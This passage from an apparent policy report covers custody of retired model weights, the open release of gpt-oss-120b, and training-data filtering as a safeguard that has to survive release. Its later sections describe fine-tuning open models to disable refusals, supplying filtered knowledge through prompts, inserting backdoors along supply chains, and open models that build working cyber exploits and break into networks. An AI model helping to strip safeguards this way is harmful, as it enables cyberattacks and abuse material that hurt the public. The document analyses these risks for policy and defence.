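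Escrow would suit a hospital that has built its systems around one company's model and can negotiate a contract. Ordinary chatbot users have no licence to the weights and no such agreement. The escrow agent also becomes a central point of failure, because it could lose the deposit, leak it or misjudge whether the conditions for release have been met.

### Splitting the key

*Threshold custody* removes the dependence on a single agent. It would work like this for a retired model:

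1. The developer packages the weights with the tokenizer, architecture, serving software and instructions, and tests that the package runs.
2. It encrypts the package with a long random key. Without the key the files are useless.
3. It stores many encrypted copies in different places. The holders can compare digests to detect damage, as LOCKSS libraries do, without being able to read the contents.
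4. It splits the key into $n$ shares, gives one to each custodian and destroys the original key. Any $k$ shares can restore the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it.
5. The custodians regularly check that they still have their shares, and issue a new set when somebody leaves.
6. If the agreed conditions for restoration occur, at least $k$ custodians combine their shares and decrypt a copy.

The standard way to split a key comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who published it in 1979. It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not. For a 3-of-5 arrangement, the developer hides the key $s$ in the formula

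$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 \pmod p$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are random numbers, $p$ is a prime number larger than the key, and "mod $p$" means keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. Custodian 1 receives $f(1)$, custodian 2 receives $f(2)$, and so on.

Suppose the key is 7, the random numbers are 3 and 5, and $p$ is 17. The five shares are then 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. If custodians 1, 3 and 5 meet, they multiply their shares by 4, 3 and 11, numbers that depend only on which custodians are present:

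$$4 \times 15 + 3 \times 10 + 11 \times 11 = 211$$

Dividing 211 by 17 leaves a remainder of 7, which is the key. With only two shares, every key from 0 to 16 would remain equally likely. Real keys are far larger, but the method is the same.

If each custodian is available with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of having at least three out of five is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}q^i(1-q)^{5-i}$$

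With $q = 0.9$, the terms for exactly three, four and five custodians are 0.0729, 0.3281 and 0.5905. They add up to 99.1%. The same formula gives the risk of theft. If an attacker has a 5% chance of getting any one share, the chance of getting three or more is about 0.12%. Other thresholds make one of the two risks worse:

| Shares needed | Custodians can restore the key | Attacker gets the key |
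|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Requiring every share is risky, even for experts. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for cryptographers, had to rerun an election because counting the votes required all three trustees' keys and one trustee had lost theirs.

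These figures assume that the custodians fail independently, but a single cause could affect several of them at once, as it could with copies. If a flaw in the custodians' shared software has a 1% chance of exposing all five shares, the risk of theft rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Encrypted copies also can't be recalled, so anyone who keeps one could read it if the cipher were broken decades later.

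No AI developer appears to have adopted threshold custody for retired models or published a detailed plan for it. Since 2025, Anthropic has required two people to approve access to the weights of its strongest models, but this is an internal protection against theft and would not outlast the company. Other fields use split keys for long-term backups. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, keeps a backup of the system's master signing key and has divided the key to that backup among seven people, any five of whom can restore it.

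### Who decides on restoration

At present, whoever owns the weights decides whether a retired model returns. Anthropic can bring back a retired Claude model whenever it likes, and doesn't have to if users ask. With escrow, the agent follows a contract. With threshold custody, at least $k$ people or institutions have to agree, so they need rules written in advance about what counts as the developer's failure, who reviews the model's safety, and whether it returns for everyone or only for researchers.

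In a 3-of-5 arrangement, any three custodians can restore the model, and any three can also end it permanently by destroying their shares. No more than two should be under the same government, because a government with authority over three could force a restoration or prevent it. The agreement should also settle ownership while the developer is solvent, because a bankruptcy court might treat the encrypted copies as the company's property and order the custodians to hand them over.

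Storing a model is easier to fund than running it. Storing ten copies of the hypothetical model would cost about $4,800 a year, which a $160,000 fund earning 3% could cover. Restoring the service would require a sponsor to pay for the chips. The sponsor would then hold the decrypted weights and could copy them, unless the custodians required the model to stay in a secure facility.

| | Character.AI after the sale | Anthropic's retired models | 3-of-5 custody |
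|---|---|---|---|
| Which failures does it survive? | The developer's bankruptcy, if the court approves the sale and the buyer keeps the service going | Retirement, but only the weights come through it | Loss of the developer and any two custodians, but only the weights come through it |
| Which central point of failure remains? | The new owner | Anthropic | None for a single custodian's loss; after restoration, whoever runs the model |
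| Who can correct it? | The new owner, if it has the staff | Anthropic | Nobody while the copies stay sealed |
| Who can stop it? | The new owner, a court or a regulator | Anthropic, or a government with power over it | Any three custodians, until someone restores the model |

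## Publishing the weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. A retired Claude model lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps the files, but so many other people and companies have copies of gpt-oss-120b that it no longer depends on OpenAI, and OpenAI can't take it back.

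### What OpenAI released

OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. The licence is irrevocable, so OpenAI can't withdraw permission from people who follow its terms.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes a fairly complete package for running the model: the weights, the tokenizer, sample code for different kinds of hardware, and software for "harmony", the format that marks who is speaking and which parts of the output a user should see. The model doesn't work correctly without harmony, so an archive with only the weights would have a much worse model than the one OpenAI released.

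OpenAI did not publish the training data or the full training code. Nvidia's catalogue entry for the model, *gpt-oss-120b*, lists the data collection as "undisclosed". Outsiders therefore could not derive the model's weights from public sources, so it fails the test of full openness that Lin and colleagues propose. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $2.50 per chip per hour, repeating the run would cost about $5 million, and whoever paid for it would have to guess at the data.

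### How the copies spread

Before the launch, OpenAI arranged for fourteen platforms to support the model. They included Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run models on a personal computer. The most important was Hugging Face, the main website where developers share AI models.

OpenAI's Hugging Face page for the model, *gpt-oss-120b*, showed 3,626,226 downloads in one month in the autumn of 2025. LM Studio's catalogue page, *gpt-oss-120b* (2025), lists another 2 million. Casper and colleagues, who also report over 3 million downloads a month, conclude that the release "was not reversible".

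There are far fewer lasting copies than downloads. A company's servers may fetch the same files every time they start, and many people delete a model after trying it. But if only one download in a thousand that month left a lasting copy, there would still be about 3,600 copies. If each holder independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing to delete theirs, the chance that all of them would agree would be $0.999^{3600}$, or less than 3%.

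OpenAI probably lost the ability to withdraw the model within hours of the launch, well before downloads reached the millions. It had accepted this in advance, warning in the model card that it would be unable "to revoke access" if attackers modified the model.

### From near the frontier to well behind it

When it came out, gpt-oss-120b did nearly as well on reasoning tests as o4-mini, a hosted model that OpenAI had released that April. Newer models have since surpassed it. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, gives gpt-oss-120b 140.8. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss-120b, scores 150.0. By April 2026, another open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had reached 151.6.

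The current leader among open-weight models is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available hosted model, scored 368.

Several groups have tried to measure this gap as a length of time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The two dates were four months apart on average.

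Epoch AI used a generous test for "significantly". It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If an open model's best estimate had to exceed the closed model's, the lag would be six months.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure, 4.4 months, by another route. It uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed models handle tasks about

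$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long. Mozilla also finds that the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This seems unlikely, since Epoch AI found that the average lag had grown slightly, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026.

The true gap is probably larger than four months. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. It also notes that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones.

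Averages like these describe whichever open model is newest, while any particular model falls further behind every day. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Anyone who preserves a set of weights should expect them to fall behind in the same way.

### How much memory a copy needs

The memory needed to hold a model's weights, which developers also call parameters, is

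$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4. Each weight takes 4 bits, and every block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight. The model has 114.71 billion parameters in the parts that use this format, and the other 2.12 billion take 16 bits each:

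$$\frac{114.71 \times 4.25 + 2.12 \times 16}{8} \approx 65.2 \text{ billion bytes}$$

That is about 65 gigabytes (GB), which matches the file size OpenAI reports. It fits on one chip with 80 GB of memory. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take 234 GB and need three such chips.

The remaining 15 GB holds the conversations in progress. With the design OpenAI describes, the stored context for one conversation of the maximum length, 131,072 tokens, takes almost 5 GB at 16-bit precision. One chip can therefore serve only two or three very long conversations at once, but many more short ones.

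Both gpt-oss models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use a small part of their parameters for each token. gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion. This makes it fast, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed much, because each token can use different parameters.

Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b has. By the same formula, it would need 5.6 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter, or about 1.5 TB at 4.25 bits.

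Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which makes K3 a useful check. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the same number of parameters and the MXFP4 format. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing power, lists the download as 1.56 TB.

A Dell server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which have 288 GB of memory each and 2.3 TB in total, can run Kimi K3. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, presumably because a machine with barely enough memory to load the model would serve many people poorly.

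Volunteers have also compressed Kimi K3 to use fewer bits per weight. By the formula, one version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, would take about 875 GB, which is still far too large for a home computer. Compression this strong also usually makes a model somewhat worse.

### What it costs, and who can pay

Chip rental prices vary considerably between providers and contracts. The table assumes round prices of $2.50 an hour for an 80 GB chip and $5 an hour for a B300, both running all year, and 2 cents per gigabyte per month for storage.

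| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 20.9 billion | 116.8 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Size at 16 bits | 42 GB | 234 GB | 5.6 TB |
| Size in compact form | 14 GB | 65 GB | About 1.5 TB |
| Smallest practical hardware | A computer with 16 GB of memory | One 80 GB chip | A server with eight B300 chips |
| Storing one copy for a year | $3 | $16 | About $370 |
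| Renting that hardware for a year | Not needed | About $22,000 | About $350,000 |
| Who could keep it running | Most people with a good laptop | A small firm, a school or a keen hobbyist | A company, a large university or a government |

Renting 64 chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $2.8 million a year. Anyone who bought the machines instead would also have to pay for electricity, spare parts and staff.

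Most users of gpt-oss-120b don't need to run it themselves, because many companies host it. In June 2026, OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-120b* listed competing hosts, two of which charged 5 and 9 cents per million input tokens and 25 and 36 cents per million output tokens. If one host closes, a customer can move to another and get the same model, which was impossible for users of GPT-4o or Claude Fable 5. The service would also continue if OpenAI went bankrupt.

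Licences can narrow this choice. Thunder Compute, another seller of computing power, notes that a company with annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can offer Kimi K3 as a paid service. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence. If Moonshot failed, the large hosts best able to run Kimi K3 might have to negotiate with whoever bought Moonshot's assets. The Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss-120b requires no such agreement.

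Running an open model takes work as well as money. In a survey of about 1,400 developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, 24% maintenance and updates, and 23% deployment complexity. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it had little reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

Avoiding dependence on large machines also means using a weaker model. Mozilla found that, on an Artificial Analysis index, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

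### What stays central

Thousands of people have copies of gpt-oss-120b, but most newcomers get open models from Hugging Face. If the site closed, existing copies would keep working, and people could still find gpt-oss-120b in other catalogues, including Nvidia's. Less popular models would be harder to find elsewhere, and so would very large ones, because few people have 1.5 TB of free storage. The volunteers behind *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* already ask for donations and describe Hugging Face storage as "the main bottleneck".

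A hub could also distribute damaged files. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and an attacker who replaced a popular model's weights there could reach many users before anyone noticed. Users can check for this as LOCKSS libraries do, by comparing a digest of the file with digests from independent holders. The check works only if someone recorded the correct digest outside the hub.

Checking the weights may not be enough. The Hugging Face instructions for loading Kimi K3.1 Pro include a setting called "trust_remote_code", which lets the user's computer run code from the model's repository. Whoever controls that repository could change the code as well as the weights. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b don't need this setting because the standard software already supports the model.

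OpenAI told users who wanted to run gpt-oss-120b with vLLM, a popular serving program, to install a special version from vLLM's website and a test version of another program, PyTorch. Both download addresses could disappear, so a careful archive would include the programs along with the weights.

gpt-oss-120b also depends on chips. It is fairly well protected, since it runs on Nvidia and AMD chips and OpenAI worked with two smaller chipmakers, Cerebras and Groq, before the launch. A year later, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* used the same model to test a chip of OpenAI's own design. Still, only a few companies make suitable chips. If supplies stopped, owners could run a copy on old hardware for some years, and gpt-oss-120b would last much longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro because it needs so little hardware.

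The release does not oblige OpenAI to make a successor. In September 2026, thirteen months after the launch, OpenAI's developer page *gpt-oss-120b* still called the model "our most powerful open-weight model". People who want a better open model have had to turn to other companies, which could also stop publishing weights, so the central point of failure for the next version is whichever developer still chooses to publish.

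### How a published model ages

The weights of gpt-oss-120b will be the same in twenty years if somebody preserves them, but the model's knowledge stops at June 2024 and will become less current over time. Users can give it a search tool to look up newer facts, but this does less to correct habits it learned in training, such as a preference for outdated programming methods.

Repairs are harder still. If researchers discovered that gpt-oss-120b often writes a particular kind of insecure code, OpenAI could publish corrected weights within days, but each host would have to replace its files, and each private user would have to hear about the fix and download it. Anyone who had compressed the model would have to compress the new weights, and those who had fine-tuned it would have to repeat the fine-tuning, if they still had the training data and were willing to do so.

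OpenAI's Hugging Face page showed 3.6 million monthly downloads and listed 62 fine-tuned versions, 54 compressed versions, 21 adapters (small add-on files that alter a model's behaviour) and two merges with other models. These 139 derivatives probably share most of the original's flaws, although fine-tuning may happen to remove some. If a hospital buys products from three suppliers that all started from gpt-oss-120b, a flaw in the base model can affect all three products, even though the hospital may think they are independent. Such a flaw is a common-cause failure, so it belongs to $c$ in the redundancy formula however many of these products the hospital buys.

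The way people choose models makes this worse. Developers publish a great many open models, but Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes their adoption as "brutally concentrated" on a few. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass through many hands and jurisdictions before they reach a user. One person along the way can insert a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, and it may be hard to work out who was responsible.

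OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in the gpt-oss models after their release, and it promised to publish the validated findings. Publishing them helps researchers and developers of later models, but it can't fix a copy whose owner never reads them, and attackers can also use the published flaws.

### What openness gains and what it gives up

The strongest argument for publishing weights is that outsiders can study the model directly. Casper and colleagues cite independent safety research on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model that was close to the frontier when it came out. gpt-oss-120b also shows its full chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer. OpenAI deliberately did not train the model to make this text look good, so that researchers could test whether reading it helps catch misbehaviour. Researchers can also repeat an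 experiment years later on exactly the same weights, which isn't possible for the many papers that relied on hosted models that have since been retired.

Publishing the weights also helps privacy, because an organisation can run the model on its own machines without having to trust an AI company with confidential records. OpenAI named AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake as early partners exploring such uses. The safety of the data still depends on how well the organisation secures its own computers.

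Open weights also disperse power. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market. A government order like the one against Claude Fable 5 could not shut down every copy of gpt-oss-120b overnight. That protection is limited for larger models, because those who can afford the chips still control trillion-parameter models.

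The same freedom means the developer cannot see how people use the model. The provider of a hosted model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

This loss matters more as open models become stronger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. A provider hosting the model might have spotted someone doing this and blocked them, but on a private server it could go unnoticed.

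For gpt-oss-120b, the trade-off looks reasonable. Before deciding to publish, OpenAI fine-tuned versions for harmful uses, tested them, and found that they stayed below its threshold for high risk. Stronger models that are easier to misuse have since made this one less important to attackers, but it remains valuable for research and private use. The case for publishing a model at today's frontier is weaker, because a mistaken judgement about its dangers would be just as permanent.

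### Survival and control

gpt-oss-120b would survive OpenAI's bankruptcy, an order to OpenAI to delete its own copy, and the closure of Hugging Face. Both the weights and the service would come through, as long as some hosts or private owners still found it worth running. Outsiders could still fine-tune the model but not rebuild it.

No single party can now eliminate the model, but its future still depends on central points of failure: the hub where new users find it, the few makers of advanced chips, and the developer of any successor.

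Anyone with the skill and hardware can correct their own copy, but nobody can correct everyone else's.

A government could realistically stop only large-scale use of the model. It could order the main hosts in its territory to drop gpt-oss-120b, and many customers would lose convenient access, but it couldn't find every office or bedroom with an 80 GB chip. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a costly server that few people own, which would make it easier to stop, at least for now, but also makes it harder to keep available.

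## Safeguards that must survive release: Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered training data

Before Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The company would not be able to monitor or correct copies of the model after release, so it tried to keep part of a dangerous skill out of the weights. A *durable safeguard* is a safety measure meant to keep working after others hold and modify the weights.

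### Safeguards that stay behind with the provider

A company that hosts a model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, runs filters like the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, and closes the accounts of people who misuse it.

Account bans can't stop people from running the model on their own machines, because they don't need an account. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but nobody has to use them.

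Refusals look more durable because training builds them into the weights. On a hosted model they last because the provider controls any further training. Once other people have the weights, they can do that training themselves, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that even fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

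After release, therefore, safety has to come from the model's lack of dangerous knowledge or from society's own defences, such as well-secured networks and companies that check orders for synthetic DNA. Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training can undo any safeguard, including missing knowledge, so developers can only hope to make that sufficiently hard.

### What Moonshot removed

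According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. As the company expanded this stage, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Moonshot AI traced the improvement to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the open release, it removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

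To measure the effect, the company used an in-house test of exploit development. Each task concerns a recently disclosed vulnerability in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds the scores of two other open models:

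| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is useful because few developers publish one like it. Comparing K3.1 Pro only with K3 would have hidden the effect of the removal, because the extra training raised the score by more than the removal lowered it. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points over K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

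Even that sixth is uncertain. All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, of which the models solved 7, 17, 18 and 19. If every model faced the same tasks, a test with fewer than 222 tasks would need 21 or a multiple of 21 to produce these figures. With 21 tasks, the whole effect of the removal is a difference of two tasks, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about a third of the time. The result would be more certain if the test had a larger multiple of 21 tasks.

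The comparison also can't show whether the safeguard is durable, because it measures the model as Moonshot released it, not after someone has trained it further. The removal also started with a model that had already been trained, so K3.1 Pro inherits whatever K3 learned about hacking in its initial training.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot's modest stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By the company's own figures, it met a version of that aim. K3.1 Pro came out slightly behind DeepSeek's open model on this test, but would have beaten it without the removal.

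### How the released model performed

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, a hosted model that a US government order had taken offline in June. Kimi's weights came out less than five months after Mythos 5 launched.

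*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi completed a 23-step attack on a small corporate network with standard protections in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10. On a harder version, where the model started outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did, though their average progress was similar. Each successful Kimi run on the harder version cost about $42.

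AISI had switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 for the test, but Kimi ran as released and refused none of the tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in joint British and American tests. The missing training data seems to have been the main protection Moonshot built into the model against this kind of misuse.

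These results show that a model can lack some security training and still attack a network about as well as the best models of a few months earlier. They don't prove that the removal failed, because AISI did not test exploit development, the skill that Moonshot had measured, and had no version of K3.1 Pro trained without the removal for comparison.

### Filtering from the start: Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, provides a stronger test of filtering, focused on biological threats. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, which let them control the training data from the start.

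Their filter first ran a quick search for documents containing several terms from a list related to dangerous biology. A small AI classifier then selected which of those documents to drop. They also tried a stricter version that dropped every document the search found. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, though Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on the experiment, note that it also removed many harmless documents.

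The main control was a model trained in the same way on unfiltered text. The researchers also added safeguards to the unfiltered model after training. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful material.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biothreats, sometimes scoring little better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated general tests did not measurably fall. The questions measure dangerous ability only indirectly, because making a weapon takes much more than answering them.

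The researchers then trained the models on biothreat-related text to see how quickly the knowledge came back. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. Earlier methods of that kind had often failed within a few dozen steps. Safeguards added after training probably fail sooner because they mostly hide knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has to learn it anew.

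Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might. The filtered models could use it because filtering had removed facts from their memory but left their general reasoning intact. Adding circuit breaking gave some protection. The weakness matters more for newer models such as K3.1 Pro, which can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long books.

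### Does the result carry over?

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) supports the basic finding. Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, out of small language models by filtering individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest, they estimate that learning medicine took 7,000 times as much computing power with filtering as without it.

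However, Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Reviewing the research as a whole, they find that filtering works best when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, and does not work well for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language.

*Deep Ignorance* leaves open whether filtering training data can work for hacking, where the dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one. This overlap is probably the biggest difference between Moonshot's case and the paper's. Much of the knowledge behind a biological threat is specialised, and a programmer or an accountant never needs it. But a model that understands how complicated software fails has most of what it needs to attack that software, and removing that understanding would ruin it as a programming assistant.

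Moonshot also intervened late, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as their models. Rathi and Radford's trend suggests that filtering works better on larger models, but Casper and colleagues point to evidence that language models can piece together knowledge from scattered hints in training data, and consider it unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering. Testing this is expensive, because a developer may not discover that a filter was too weak until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

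### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI assumed that people would modify it and tried to find out how dangerous they could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the test. OpenAI trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges. It then compared both with existing open and closed models.

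Both versions did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did, but would not advance the frontier much. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on one test of practical biology laboratory knowledge. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models of the time did about as well. This supports OpenAI's claim that the release added little, but it also means several developers had already published models close to the frontier on this measure.

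This kind of test is much more informative than recording that an unmodified model refuses a harmful request. OpenAI's researchers had better tools and more expertise than most attackers, so their result is a reasonable estimate of what a skilled team could have achieved in August 2025. The gpt-oss filter may have failed partly because a model with a web browser can look up what the filter removed.

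The comparison with o3 is the weaker part of the argument. People who used o3 had to get past OpenAI's filters and risked losing their accounts. A modified gpt-oss-120b could be somewhat less capable than o3 and still be more useful to an attacker, because it would not refuse and nobody would be monitoring its use.

### Strength as a cost

Enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the label "tamper-proof" is not very informative. It would be more useful to state how much of the capability somebody could restore, and what skills, money, data and time they would need. Zhang similarly proposes describing possible attackers before testing begins, in terms of their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and patience.

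The *Deep Ignorance* result shows why one number isn't enough. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the longest attack needed about

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed could do that in about nine hours, which would cost around $22 at $2.50 an hour. Ten thousand steps sounds like a formidable barrier, but for a model this small the chip time is trivial. The real obstacles are finding suitable text and knowing what to do with it, and a token count measures neither.

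The hardware needed to run K3.1 Pro is also a serious obstacle to misuse. Tse and colleagues expect that misuse of the largest open models will come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The model's size therefore gives some protection, but this will shrink as chips get cheaper.

Moonshot's scores allow a rough estimate of how much its removal hinders an attacker who doesn't modify the model. If every task is equally hard and attempts are independent, a model with probability $p$ of success on one attempt solves a share $1-(1-p)^3$ of the tasks within three attempts. That makes $p$ about 54% without the removal and 43% with it. With a fourth attempt, the released model would solve 89% of tasks, close to the 90.5% that the other version solves within three. On these assumptions, an attacker needs about one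 extra attempt to make up for the removal. The true effect could be larger, since some tasks may now be beyond the model however many attempts it gets.

An attacker can also go elsewhere. If defeating a safeguard costs $C_d$ and getting the same capability from another source costs $C_a$, the protection it really offers is

$$\min(C_d,\ C_a)$$

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. As long as anyone can download a DeepSeek model that scores slightly higher on Moonshot's test, even a perfect safeguard on Kimi would do little to stop exploit development. The safeguard would still matter for anything Kimi does better than its rivals.

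Both costs fall over time. The published weights stay the same, but chips get cheaper, training methods improve, and other AI systems can help with the work. If $C_d$ halves every $h$ years, then after $t$ years it is

$$C_d(t) = C_d(0) \times 2^{-t/h}$$

If the cost of defeating a safeguard halved every year, one that costs $10 million to defeat today would cost about $10,000 in ten years. If the cost halved every six months, it would fall that far in five years. Nobody has measured the actual rate. A provider can strengthen a hosted model's safeguards as attacks improve, but an open-weight model has to withstand future attacks with the protection it had at release, for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

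The fall in $C_a$ can give a developer some comfort, but the danger has only moved to another model. Once newer open models are more capable, few attackers will bother with an old one, which is roughly what has happened to gpt-oss-120b.

A pre-release test can therefore show that a model is dangerous more convincingly than it can show that it is safe. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, made this point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. If the testers fail to restore a capability, a more skilful team might succeed, or the same team might a year later.

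### Defences outside the model

Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, because more organisations can check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Zhang is doubtful because a defender has to guard against every weakness while an attacker needs to find only one, and because an early poll of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

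The British tests partly support both views. Kimi broke into networks with ordinary protections, but it failed in all 12 attempts on a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. Good basic security can evidently still keep out a model of this strength. But OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Astra models broke into the same network in every completed run, and Faisal reports that AISI expects open models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

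The delay before open models catch up gives defenders time to prepare. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months for offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A large company might secure its network in that time, but a small hospital with old equipment probably couldn't.

### Control of Kimi K3.1 Pro after release

The protection from filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data would survive Moonshot's bankruptcy, since every unmodified copy was trained without the filtered-out information and nobody needs to maintain the safeguard. Filtering gives much less protection against people who supply the information themselves, and no published result shows how well that protection withstands further training.

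Moonshot's choice of what to remove from the training data is the central point of failure for this safeguard. The company made that choice once, so any mistake in it is now in every copy of the model and counts as a common cause in the redundancy formula.

As with gpt-oss-120b, owners can correct only their own copies. Moonshot can filter its next model more strictly.
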